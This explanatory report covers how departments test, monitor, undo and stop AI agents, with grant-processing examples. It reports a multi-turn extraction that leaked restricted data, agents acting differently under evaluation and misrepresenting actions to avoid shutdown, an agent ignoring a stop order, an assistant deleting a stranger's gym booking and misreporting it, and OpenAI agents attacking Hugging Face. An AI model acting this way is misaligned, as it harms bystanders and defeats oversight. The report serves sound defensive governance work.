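City Developments, a Singapore property company, has an internal multi-agent chatbot that answers managers' questions about the business. Managers may see only the data for their own area, so the company wanted to know whether the system would leak data from other areas. It had Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, test this with seven user accounts and four kinds of data: property, financial, commercial and hospitality. The testers knew whether the system should answer for each of the 28 combinations of account and data.

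IMDA describes how the testers logged in with a restricted account, held a conversation and gradually introduced indirect questions about data outside the account's permissions. For example, a user with access to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. The testers then compared the answer with the one an authorised account received. Language models sometimes invent figures, so this comparison helps distinguish leaked data from an invented answer.

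The system refused direct requests for restricted data, and it refused an indirect request at the start of a conversation. But it complied when the testers made the same indirect request after several legitimate questions. They could also offer a partly correct detail and get the system to correct it. Testing with only single questions would have missed these leaks.

In this system, an agent checked the user's role before passing on the question. It would be safer for the database to check the user's permissions itself, because it would then withhold the hotel's revenue data from an unauthorised user regardless of what they had said to the agent.

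After City Developments fixed the leak, Knovel repeated the tests. The restricted data was now secure, but the system had begun refusing to explain how it reached its answers, although it had explained them before the fix. Deployers should therefore rerun all their tests after a repair, including those the agent has already passed. The two rounds covered roughly 1,000 interactions and took Knovel about 240 hours and City Developments about 50. A small department may struggle to find that much time for every agent.

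### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the grant agent processes 300 test applications without a failure. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1 per cent, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and the chance is smaller at higher rates. The result therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

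If the department then gives the agent 10,000 applications a month, a failure rate just under that limit would mean about 100 failures a month on average. The true number could be much lower, but the test cannot show that it is. For larger tests, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a month at that limit, in 10,000 tasks |
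|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Whether 100 failures are acceptable depends on what they are. An officer can easily correct 100 wrong tags, but 100 applicants who miss a deadline because the agent overlooked a missing document may lose their grants.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- the runs are independent of one another;
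- the test applications are a fair sample of the live ones;
- the graders notice every failure;
- the agent and its surroundings stay the same after release.

The department can easily break the first assumption by running 30 applications ten times each. If the agent always handles a given application the same way, the repeats add no evidence, and the department has only 30 clean cases, which puts the limit at almost 10 per cent. The sample may also leave out something important, such as handwritten forms. If the graders notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles from about 1 to about 2 per cent. This is a concern with automated grading, in which Baek and colleagues found gaps in interpretation.

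The calculation does not hold for attacks, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random. Someone who finds a hidden instruction that works will use it repeatedly, so a failure rate of 1 per cent in tests could become nearly 100 per cent in an attack.

### Agents that behave differently under evaluation

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners themselves raise a more fundamental objection to assuming that an agent will behave the same after release. They warn that agents may show a kind of "awareness" of an evaluation and change their behaviour to get good results. They connect this with the way designers optimise agents for performance on important tests. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, since a model may simply have learned to be more careful in situations that look like tests, such as those with invented companies and unusually tidy inboxes.

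A 2026 study by Baek and colleagues provides some evidence for this concern. They tried to make their environments realistic by using common tool software, adjusting dates to fit the story and masking file paths that might have revealed the simulation. When they reviewed the runs, they still found what they call "simulation-aware behavior". This suggests that tests are hard to disguise, but it does not establish that the agents behaved better because they were aware of the simulation. An agent that treats the people in a test as fictional might even be more careless with their data.

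If the grant agent sends doubtful cases to an officer during tests but guesses in live work, running 30,000 tests instead of 300 will not reveal the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend varying the timing and conditions of evaluations to see whether the results change. The department could also run the agent on old applications whose correct outcomes it knows, since real files should contain fewer signs that the agent is being tested.

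The main reply to the objection is that tests were never meant to be the only evidence. With a gradual release and continued monitoring, the department can observe how the agent handles real applications while few people depend on it. This works well for errors that are fairly common and easy to repair, but a first stage of 500 applications will probably not include a disaster that happens once in 10,000. The department has to rely on limiting what the agent can do to protect against such rare disasters.

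### Expanding in stages

IMDA says a deployer can expand who uses an agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. In the grant example, if the first stage covers 500 applications a month, a failure rate just under 1 per cent means about five failures a month instead of 100. Staff can examine each one before the agent gets more work.

Singapore's GovTech followed this approach with its coding assistants. It tested Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode for common failures and attacks before introducing them in October 2025, and it added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the assistants, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had less access to data. The assistants could not use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools.

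During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and tried a way for developers to connect to approved tools from inside a sandbox. It also had testers attack these safeguards. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published its account in May 2026, extends the assistants to developers in other agencies, then to vendors and contractors. New tools, starting with the design program Figma, go first to GovTech's developers because they are the most experienced users.

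In the first phase, developers also found the original arrangement for approved tools too cumbersome because it required complex software on their own machines. GovTech replaced it with a simpler one before staff had reason to work around it.

IMDA does not report how many errors the assistants made or what results GovTech required before moving to the second phase. Without a threshold, a rollout may expand only because time has passed and people want the product. The grants department could decide in advance not to let the agent handle more than 500 applications a month until staff have checked 1,000 live cases and found no serious error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that deployers should also be ready to reduce an agent's autonomy and access after failures.

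### Automation drift

Even a well-tested agent can move away from its approved use over time. The Government of Canada calls this automation drift, and includes changes in people as well as in software. The grant agent's answers may become less accurate because the application form has changed, or the agent may begin to do things outside its original scope. Officers may also start treating its note that an application "looks incomplete" as a decision to reject it, even though the agent has not changed. Monitoring the software alone would not detect this, so managers also have to look at how staff use the results.

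Statement AGT.8 of the Australian addendum requires agencies to monitor each agent and the system as a whole. This monitoring includes how an agent interacts with its environment, which would matter in a case like the wrong payment. The Digital Transformation Agency also wants agencies to track changes in constraints and authorisations, which would reveal a temporary permission that had become permanent unnoticed.

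To keep the volume of logs manageable, IMDA recommends prioritizing high-risk activities such as payments and database changes. A simple alert might go off when an agent tries to open a forbidden file or calls the same tool too many times in a few minutes. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may justify stopping the agent until a person has looked at them.

Alerts catch only predefined problems or behaviour that looks unusual, so an agent that confidently misreads a new form may not trigger any. The Government of Canada therefore recommends occasional spot checks, which can find large problems but easily miss small ones. If the grant agent's error rate rose from 1 to 3 per cent, a random check of 50 applications would still have about a 22 per cent chance of finding no errors. Staff would do better to check more of the cases where an error would be serious, along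 with a small random sample of the rest.

The Government of Canada advises departments to have experts do some of the agent's tasks by hand, which lets departments compare the experts' answers with the agent's. The experts should not see the agent's answers first, because they may just agree with them. When the answers differ, the agent may be right, and the Government of Canada accepts that the comparison may show that people need retraining. It also asks departments to look for differences in outcomes between groups. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time could still make most of its mistakes on applications from people with unusual documents, such as recent immigrants.

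### When a change requires a new assessment

A deployer's test results apply to the agent as it was when tested. The Government of Canada tells departments to reassess the risks when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, or when the relevant law or policy changes. For example, a new privacy rule might make the grant agent's use of old applications unacceptable even though the software has not changed.

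The Canadian list surprisingly omits a change of model, even though a new model could alter how the agent interprets every instruction. IMDA includes model updates, along with changes in the business and signs of worse performance. Departments that buy an agent should ask the vendor to tell them before it replaces the model, or they may not know that they need to test again.

IMDA would match the depth of the review to the change. Small changes to a prompt could get a light review, a new model or greater autonomy would get a full one, and changes that affect high-stakes decisions might require an immediate new risk assessment. This saves effort, but it is hard to tell in advance which changes are small. When City Developments fixed a leak, the system stopped giving explanations. Adding "be brief" to the grant agent's prompt could make it omit a document from its request to an applicant. A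 sensible light review would skip the meetings but still rerun the tests, which takes little effort once the department has automated them.

### Retiring an agent

The Government of Canada tells departments that retire an agent to remove its access, archive the required records and write down what they learned. Removing access matters most for security. If the grant program ends but the agent's account stays open, an attacker who finds its key can still read every application. The department also has to check whether any other agent or workflow depends on the agent.

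Australia's technical standard already requires agencies to decommission an AI system's computing resources securely. The Digital Transformation Agency adds that agencies using agents should shut down each agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and properly remove or repurpose its tools and logs. The memory is easy to overlook, and the grant agent's memory could still contain applicants' bank details long after the program has closed.

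The Australian wording on logs is risky if an agency reads it as permission to delete them immediately. An applicant may challenge a refusal months after the agent is retired, and the logs may be the only record of which documents it opened and what output it gave the officer. The agency should archive the records it has to keep before deleting the agent's own copies.

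## Recoverability: undoing or repairing what an agent did

Even after 300 clean test runs, the grant agent could still fail about 100 times a month, so the department needs a way to repair its mistakes. The Government of Canada's principle of recoverability is that staff should be able to steer an agent easily, pause or stop it when necessary, and quickly return to a safe, stable state. Departments should also assume that attackers may eventually compromise an agent, its tools or its passwords. Backups and undo tools therefore shouldn't depend on the agent's account. PocketOS, for example, lost its backups when its agent deleted them along with the database.

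### Actions, systems and people

Recovery can involve three kinds of work:

- undoing a single action, for example by changing one record back to its earlier value;
- restoring a whole system to its state before the fault;
- putting things right for the people affected, by telling them what happened, correcting a decision or paying compensation.

Suppose the grant agent wrongly marks applications as withdrawn. An officer can change one status back in seconds. If hundreds are wrong, the department may prefer to restore the database from that morning's backup. By then, some applicants may have received an automatic notice and taken out a loan to replace the grant. Correcting the database won't help them until somebody contacts them.

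The Government of Canada's definition of reversibility blurs the difference between preventing a mistake and undoing one, because it lists previews and approvals alongside versions, restore points and rollback. Previews and approvals can prevent a mistake, but they can't undo one that a reviewer has missed. A department that counted approval prompts as proof of reversibility might find, after a bad approval, that it had no way to undo the action.

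Rollback is ambiguous too, since it can mean restoring the agent or undoing what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it as a way to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours". An organisation might do this by reinstating last week's model and prompt, which may stop new mistakes but leaves the old ones in the database. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on how agents can change course mid-task, makes a similar distinction. Developers can always roll back the information an agent is working with by removing the most recent text, but they can only partly roll back the agent's changes to the outside world.

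The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* recommends rollback and kill switches to contain harm and restore "the last known safe state". It links this advice to the criterion on decommissioning. Agencies need rollback most while an agent is in service, so they should set it up before launch.

### Versions, restore points and delayed actions

A version history keeps the earlier values of each record, so staff can restore one record without affecting the others. A restore point is a copy of a whole system at one moment. Rolling back to it is quick but also erases every correct change made since then. Both have to exist before the agent makes a mistake, and an organisation may not keep them for long. If a document system keeps old versions for 30 days, staff who discover an error on day 31 can no longer restore the earlier version.

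Neither method can retrieve an email after it leaves the organisation, but software can delay sending it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that makes an agent's reversible changes in a shadow copy and holds its outward-facing actions in an outbox. The system checks the whole sequence of actions before saving the changes and carrying out the held actions. In the paper's own evaluation, this reduced irreversible failures, with modest delays and a modest number of extra approvals.

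With an outbox, the grant agent could prepare 40 letters to applicants, and if a check found the wrong deadline, staff could delete them all before anyone received one. This protection ends when the software releases the letters. If the check misses the error, the department has to write to all 40 people again.

### Compensating actions

When staff can't undo an action, they can sometimes offset it with another, such as a refund. The technical origin of this method is *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which addresses long-running database transactions that delay shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed dividing a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other work can run between them. The database system guarantees that either all the steps succeed or compensating transactions repair the partial result.

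An agent that arranges an official's trip could work in the same way. It books a flight (T₁), books a hotel (T₂) and tries to register the official for a conference (T₃). The flight and hotel each have a compensating action, C₁ and C₂, which cancels the booking. If the conference is full, T₃ fails and the software cancels the bookings in reverse order, so the completed steps are:

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

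The official again has no trip, but the department may have paid a cancellation fee. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain that compensation undoes a transaction's effects semantically, without necessarily restoring the earlier state. Their example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have led the shop to order new stock and add the customer to its mailing list. The shop needs a policy on whether to give cash or credit, cancel the stock order, and keep the customer on the list. Software can sometimes work out a compensating action from its records, but otherwise a programmer has to define it in advance.

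Korth and colleagues also require a compensating transaction to finish once it has begun. For an agent, this means someone has to take over if the hotel's website rejects the cancellation.

Researchers are now applying sagas to agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM generates compensating actions when it sets up a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and can revert them. Such mechanisms are still rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

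It would be safer for deployers to specify a compensating action for each tool before an agent starts work than to tell the agent to clean up after itself. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), an agent with only a prompt asking it to recover will try, but has to infer what it needs from the context and its tools' descriptions. It might infer wrongly and cancel a hotel that an official had booked herself.

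A repair can also fail because nobody knows whether the original action took place. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error message from a web service doesn't prove that nothing happened. If a payment service returns an error after moving the money, an agent that tries again may pay twice. Even if the agent keeps a record of the first request, the payment service won't necessarily recognise the second as a duplicate. The deployer should therefore have the agent check the account before it retries or asks for a refund.

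### Which actions are hard to reverse

Singapore's IMDA warns that an agent's changes may be hard to reverse if they trigger downstream obligations, as a contract or sale does. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Six common actions, roughly in order of difficulty, show how the problem grows:

| Action | Possible repair | What may remain |
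|---|---|---|
| **Moving a meeting** | Move it back | Participants may have filled the original time |
| **Editing a record** | Restore the earlier version | Someone may have made a decision based on the wrong value |
| **Sending an email** | Send a correction | The recipient has read it and may have forwarded it |
| **Making a payment** | Ask the bank or recipient to return the money | The recipient may refuse or have spent it |
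| **Signing a contract** | Negotiate a release | The other party may demand compensation |
| **Disclosing personal data** | Ask recipients to delete it and warn the people concerned | Nobody can be sure that every copy is gone |

How hard an action is to undo depends largely on who controls the result. A department controls its own calendar and records, but it needs a supplier's agreement to get out of a contract. Deleting the contract from the department's files would leave the supplier's copy and rights intact. *Always-On Agents* makes the general point that outside effects often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own them.

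Circumstances can change which actions are harder to undo. A department can recover $20 from another department more easily than it can move a meeting back after five people have changed their flights. *Revisable by Design* classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost would be prohibitive, and it assesses a task from its tools before the agent starts. This helps with planning but can miss such differences, because one calendar tool may handle both meetings and flights. *POLAR* instead gives each action a graded score just before the agent takes it, based on the cost of reversing the action and its possible side effects. The score can only include side effects the software has information about.

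### Legal review where no full undo exists

The Government of Canada tells departments to assess whether the impact of an irreversible action is acceptable. Staff should be able to preview and approve the action beforehand, and should have clear ways to withdraw it, adjust it or notify people afterwards. Departments should also conduct legal reviews to identify uses that are unsuitable because an agent's actions can't be fully undone or because the law doesn't allow them to be reversed.

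The second can arise even when the action is technically easy to undo. An employee can change "approved" to "refused" in a grants database with one click, but the department may have no legal power to withdraw a grant just because an agent approved it by mistake. A public records law may also require the department to keep an incorrect entry and add a correction, in which case an undo button that erased the entry would break the law.

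Lawyers should be involved early, as the example of a refusal letter shows. If the grant agent sends one by mistake, the department can send a correction within the hour. But if the first letter started the time limit for an appeal, a lawyer would need to say whether the correction cancels or restarts that time limit. The department may decide to let the agent draft refusals but never send them.

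The guide does not define "inappropriate". Lawyers can advise on whether a department may correct a disclosure of medical records and what it would owe the patients, but the official who answers for the program should decide whether the agent's benefit justifies that risk. Departments should also repeat the legal review when an agent gets a new tool, since an agent that could only edit drafts may now be able to sign or send them.

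### How long a repair takes

The Government of Canada suggests three measures that managers can use to show that their safeguards work: how long it takes to pause an agent, how long it takes to fix the problem and how many cases are affected. An example with illustrative numbers shows how the three are connected.

Suppose a faulty agent wrongly alters 30 records a minute. Staff take 20 minutes to detect the problem and another five to pause the agent. The number of wrong records is the rate multiplied by the total time:

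30 × (20 + 5) = 750 records

If each record takes four minutes to repair, the department needs 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, of staff time. Faster detection, a faster pause, a rate limit or a quicker method of repair would each reduce the work:

| Change to the example | Wrong records | Hours of repair |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 750 | 50 |
| **Detection in 10 minutes** | 450 | 30 |
| **Pausing in 1 minute** | 630 | 42 |
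| **A rate limit of 10 records a minute** | 250 | About 17 |
| **A version history that cuts each repair to 1 minute** | 750 | 12.5 |

The three suggested measures leave out the time to detect a problem, which matters most here because the agent alters 600 of the 750 records before anyone notices. A department that measured from when an employee tried to shut the agent off could report that it took only five minutes, even though most of the damage happened earlier. It should measure from the first wrong action, which it can find in a log that the agent cannot alter.

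Four employees working full-time on the 50 hours of repairs would need 12.5 hours each, or almost two working days. During that time, other staff might rely on records that are still wrong. The department could mark all 750 records as unreliable first, then repair the ones that affect payments or deadlines.

Restoring the whole database to its state 25 minutes earlier might be faster. If employees had made 200 correct changes in that time, repeating them at four minutes each would take about 13 hours. If people had also submitted applications online, the restored database wouldn't contain them, and the applicants might not know to apply again. The department would need to save those applications separately before restoring the database.

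Managers can't measure "time to pause" or "time to fix" for an agent that has never failed, so they will have to get their first figures from a drill. In the guide's ticket example, staff had a "pretested" step for reopening tickets before the agent went into service. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organisations to test how they would detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent. For the records agent, the department could plant errors in a copy of the database, without telling the staff on duty when, and measure the time from the first error to the last repair.

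### The gym waiting list

An Australian gym-booking incident in August 2026 shows that even a minor action by an agent can be hard to undo. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, a man identified as Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked his assistant, which ran on the OpenClaw software, whether it could move him up. The assistant removed the customer in first place, then reported that it had "tested" this and that Andrew was now third. When he asked it to undo the removal, it replied that it could not add the customer back.

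Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. This flaw let the agent take someone off the waiting list but not put them back. In IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the assistant told Andrew that the customer would have to rejoin at the back and that it should have tested the move first. The assistant had run its "test" on the live waiting list, so the test itself removed the customer.

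The story comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports considerable public scepticism about it. IBTimes UK also reports that he took first place, which doesn't fit the assistant's message that he had moved from fourth to third. But the problem of repair would be much the same even if only the central claim were true.

Andrew could not undo the removal, but the gym probably could. An employee with access to the booking system might put the customer back in first place if the system had kept the original order. Restoring the whole list from a backup would be riskier, because it would also erase any bookings others had made since the backup. If a place in the class had opened up, the next person on the list might already have taken it. Sending that person away would harm another bystander, so the gym would do better to offer the removed customer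 an extra place or a free class.

All of these repairs depend on someone telling the gym and the customer what happened. Andrew had the assistant write to the software supplier about the flaw, which may protect other customers, but IBTimes UK found no sign that anyone had told the customer why the booking disappeared. By Canada's measures, only one case was affected, but no repair time can be reported because no published account mentions a repair.

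The agent could have warned Andrew in a preview that it was about to remove a stranger and couldn't restore their place. He might then have refused, but he stood to gain from the removal because it moved him up. In its advice on the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users. For other people's bookings, a firm block in the gym's software would be safer than relying on the judgment of the agent or its user.

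### When others have already acted

Database researchers have long studied the problem the gym may have with the next person on the list. Korth and colleagues call a transaction dependent if it has read data that an earlier transaction changed. If the system undoes the earlier transaction, it may also have to undo the dependent one, then everything that depended on that. Most databases avoid this by hiding changes until they are final, but hiding them is impractical when the work takes days or several people need to see it as it develops.

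Agents often work in those conditions. If an agent enters a wrong address at 9 a.m., another system may print a letter at 10 and a courier may deliver it the next day. Correcting the address won't bring the letter back. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking each outside action to the records that justified it. Staff who find a wrong record can then list the letters, payments and other actions that came from it. In the example with 750 wrong records, perhaps only 60 led to letters, and staff could phone those people first.

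The department cannot tell from the links what recipients did next, so it has to ask them, and it may never get a reliable answer. Someone who received another person's benefit letter may have thrown it away or posted a photograph of it online.

### Easy undo and looser limits

Deployers may also give an agent too much freedom because they can undo its actions. There is a good argument for some freedom, since a mistake that staff can reverse in seconds deserves less scrutiny than one they can't reverse. Canada's rule on human review exempts actions that are both low-impact and trivially reversible, and the government also expects recoverability to make experiments with agents safer.

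But an action can be reversed in practice only if somebody notices the mistake in time. With the fortnightly audits that IMDA describes at Dayos, access granted by mistake could remain in place for two weeks, or longer if the request isn't in the audit sample.

Small mistakes also become a problem in large numbers. Repairing one record takes four minutes, which may seem too little to justify an approval step, but repairing 750 takes more than a week of one person's time. A deployer that removes approvals because mistakes are easy to undo should therefore keep the rate limits.

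Before loosening any limit, the deployer should compare how long a mistake is likely to go unnoticed with how long it stays reversible. If a bank can recall a payment for one hour and staff check payments once a week, the deployer should treat those payments as irreversible.

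## Pause mechanisms outside the agent

Staff can't finish repairing the damage from a faulty agent while it is still running. The Government of Canada therefore asks departments to maintain a "pause and disable mechanism" (which it also calls a kill switch) outside the agent or agentic system, along with a recovery plan for unintended actions. Its guide covers this requirement in a single sentence, so departments have to decide what the switch should act on, who may use it and what condition it should leave their systems in.

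### Pausing, stopping, disabling and retiring

Suppose an agent is checking a batch of grant applications and staff notice odd results halfway through. If they pause the agent, it takes no further action but keeps its place, and it can carry on once somebody has looked into the problem. If they stop it, the batch ends and the agent needs a new instruction to begin again, which could still come from a scheduled job or a colleague who hasn't heard about the problem. Disabling the agent prevents this by removing something it needs to run, such as its account. Retiring it is permanent and includes deleting its data.

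Pausing an agent is a good response when staff have doubts about it, because a pause does little harm if the alarm is false. If an attacker may have taken over the agent, staff should disable it, since the attacker might be able to resume a paused agent. Retirement is not an emergency measure, because wiping the agent's memory during an incident could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

### Why the switch should not depend on the agent

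The argument for an external mechanism has four steps:

1. An agent may make a mistake, misread an instruction or come under an attacker's control.
2. If the agent has to carry out the order to stop, the order works only if the agent receives it, interprets it correctly and acts on it.
3. The fault that made someone want to stop the agent may also prevent this.
4. A dependable stop therefore has to act on something the agent does not control.

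The ticket closures and the deleted PocketOS database are strong evidence for the first step. The second step applies to any stop sent as a message, such as a user typing "stop" into a chat window. An agent partway through a long series of actions may not process the message until the series ends, and even then the message is only more text for the model to interpret.

The safety researcher in Yan's paper ran into the problem in the third step when her agent ignored her order to stop deleting messages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. The argument for a pause mechanism outside the agent doesn't depend on such behaviour, though, because an agent can also fail to stop through an ordinary misunderstanding.

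Many faults leave an agent able to follow an instruction to stop. Giving that instruction can then be the least disruptive way to stop it, because the agent can finish what it is doing and report how far it got. Staff can reasonably try this first when a short delay would do no harm, as long as they have another way to stop the agent ready.

A stop button on a web page still depends on the agent if pressing it only sends the agent a message. Even an external off switch can fail if the agent has administrator rights on the server that runs it. The agent might restart itself or change the switch's settings, perhaps by accident while fixing something else. Before launch, the department should check whether the agent's permissions would let it undo the stop.

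The Canadian wording, "external to the AI agent or agentic system", leaves some room for interpretation. An agentic system includes the software that coordinates its agents, so a switch built into that software would be outside every agent but still inside the system. A fault in the software could then disable the switch. Departments would do better to have at least one switch outside the whole system.

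The Governance Institute of Australia objects that a "big red button" mentality undermines accountability, and says preventing agents from going wrong matters more. A stop button does nothing until somebody presses it, and a manager who has one may feel less need to limit an agent's permissions. But the Institute also wants incident-response protocols and a mandatory fail-safe mechanism for high-risk systems, so it differs from the Canadian approach mainly in emphasis.

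### Where a pause can act

An agent relies on several things that staff can switch off:

| Point | What a pause there halts | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Process** (the running program) | The loop in which the model picks each next action | Sub-agents that run as separate programs; jobs already in other systems; software that restarts the agent automatically |
| **Orchestration layer** (the software that assigns tasks to agents) | New tasks for all the agents it manages | Steps already under way; agents that staff run separately |
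| **Tool gateway** (a checkpoint between agents and other systems) | Selected actions, such as all payments | Actions that take another route; requests it has already passed on |
| **Credentials** (accounts and keys) | Access to every system that checks them | Systems that checked them earlier and don't check again; other credentials the agent can use |
| **Network** | Traffic between the agent and other systems | Damage within the isolated area; jobs already waiting elsewhere |

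Shutting down an agent may not stop jobs it has already queued in other systems, and these jobs are easy to overlook. Suppose the grant agent has given the mail system 200 letters to send at 6 p.m. At 5 p.m., staff discover that the letters give the wrong deadline and shut down the agent's process. The mail system will still send the letters at 6. Revoking the agent's credentials might not help either, if the mail system checked them only when it accepted the letters. Staff have to hold the queue in the mail system itself, so the department should list in advance every place where an agent's work can wait.

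Sub-agents are harder to list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may create them in ways operators can't always see. One solution is to run an agent and everything it creates in a single closed environment that staff can switch off as a whole. Staff would still have to deal with any work that had already left it.

The orchestration layer is a natural place for a pause, because it can withhold new tasks while current ones finish. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) recommends such a layer but says an "orchestration agent" may fill the role. The pause control should be ordinary software, because if a model has to interpret the order to pause, the stop again depends on an agent. The layer may also cause the problem. In one of the joint guide's scenarios, a small orchestration flaw makes agents replan and hand tasks to each other until they strain the system's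 resources. Staff might then be unable to pause the agents through the overloaded layer and have to stop the agents' processes or revoke their credentials.

A tool gateway causes less disruption, since staff can block payments and letters while the grant agent continues to read applications. IMDA suggests that Model Context Protocol servers could act as this kind of control point, because they sit between agents and an organisation's systems. A gateway works poorly for computer-use agents, which can reach the same systems through a browser.

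Revoking credentials is the better choice if an attacker may have copied the agent's keys, because the attacker could keep using them after the agent's process ends. Keys that expire quickly also cut off the agent automatically. For example, if separate software has to renew the agent's access every 15 minutes, the agent loses access soon after the renewals stop, even if nobody can find its process. The department should give each agent its own account, because revoking a shared account may also stop agents that are working properly.

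Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, sees these gaps as a basic difficulty with agents. Perez writes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that control over an agentic system is divided among many actors, and that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. A department should therefore be able to intervene at two or more points, such as the gateway for a limited pause and the credentials for a complete one.

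### What a safe state requires

An abrupt stop can do harm. Suppose an agent is paying 400 grants of $2,000 each and updates the department's records only when the batch is finished. Staff end its process after 150 payments. The records still list all 400 grants as unpaid, so if someone restarts the batch, 150 recipients get paid twice, at a cost of $300,000. If the agent updated the records after each payment, at most one grant would be paid twice, and only if the stop came between a payment and its record.

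Perez contrasts the simple stop of an escalator with the sequenced shutdown of a process plant. An agent that makes linked changes in several systems is more like the plant. To shut down the payment batch in sequence, staff would block new payments, let any payment under way finish, and hold the queue. They would then compare the bank's list of payments with the department's records and mark the point from which the agent may resume. If a step can't finish, staff may need a compensating action.

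Letting an agent finish its current step before it pauses takes time, which staff may not have. If an agent is deleting files by mistake, stopping it partway is better than letting it finish. The department needs both a pause that lets the current step finish and an emergency stop that interrupts it, with simple instructions on when to use each.

People may also depend on the agent's work. If the grant agent checks 500 applications a day and four employees can each check 30 by hand, a pause adds 380 applications a day to the backlog. After five days, 1,900 are waiting, and the manager is under pressure to restart the agent before anyone has found the fault. IMDA warns that employees may no longer know how to do critical work manually when an agent is unavailable. A recovery plan should specify who will do the work and which cases come first, such as applications close to a deadline.

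The plan also needs conditions for restarting. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

He gives an example of a more orderly restart. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the method, and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. A department could similarly fix an agent's fault, rerun the tests, let the agent produce only drafts at first, and restore its power to send anything or make payments last.

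### How Australia, Singapore and the joint guide handle a stop

Australia's requirement is hard to find. In a table introducing the addendum, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) links kill switches and rollback to Criterion 147, under decommissioning. But the DTA's text for that criterion covers only permanent closure, so it would not help an official who needed to pause an agent in an emergency. *Statement 41* of the original standard separates disabling computing resources (Criterion 146) from wiping or repurposing them (Criterion 147).

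Criterion AGT.3.4, which the Digital Transformation Agency places in the design stage, requires agencies to embed fail-safes. This includes "setting minimum technical requirements for implementing kill switches" and connecting the switches to operational controls. The criterion does not supply the technical requirements, so each agency has to write its own. It also lists kill switches alongside ways for an agent to assess and correct itself, but does not specify, as Canada's shorter sentence does, that a switch has to work when the agent fails.

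Singapore's IMDA concentrates on how strong the intervention should be, and advises deployers to decide on one for each type of alert. It suggests scheduled reviews, temporary halts and, for a catastrophic malfunction or compromise, termination and a fallback. If the grant agent replied slowly, the problem might wait for the weekly review. An attempt to open a forbidden file would halt the run, and evidence of an attacker would lead staff to disable the agent and take over its work.

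This approach avoids shutting down a service over every anomaly, but it depends on grading alerts correctly, and a serious attack may look minor at first. Deployers can handle some failures with a fixed limit, so that nobody has to notice the failure or judge how serious it is. Cyber Sierra's questionnaire system, for example, ends a run if the agent's answer still fails the automatic checks after three attempts.

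The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners' advice on operating agents includes controls that don't rely on the agent's own judgment, such as monitoring that triggers a pause when behaviour departs from a baseline, and limits that interrupt long-running tasks. These add to a fail-safe default under which an uncertain agent stops and asks a person. That default won't stop an agent that is confidently wrong. The agencies have no separate requirement for a kill switch.

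They also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This comes closest to Canada's external mechanism, and it can take effect before anyone reads the alert. The agencies would let a system keep running partially where that is safe, so the grant agent might lose the power to send letters but still sort applications. A false alarm would then do less harm than if it shut the agent down completely.

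### Two incidents that OpenAI discovered late

Two incidents in 2026 show how much a pause depends on detection. Both involved a developer's own agents, not agents that a government department or other customer had deployed.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Perez, about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

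Hugging Face knew about the attack but could only defend its own systems, because it had no control over the agents. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source but didn't know what they were doing, so a faster off switch would not have helped until someone there linked the attack to the agents.

Detection took even longer in the Services Australia case that McMullen describes. An OpenAI agent gained access to files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and Services Australia learned of it in September.

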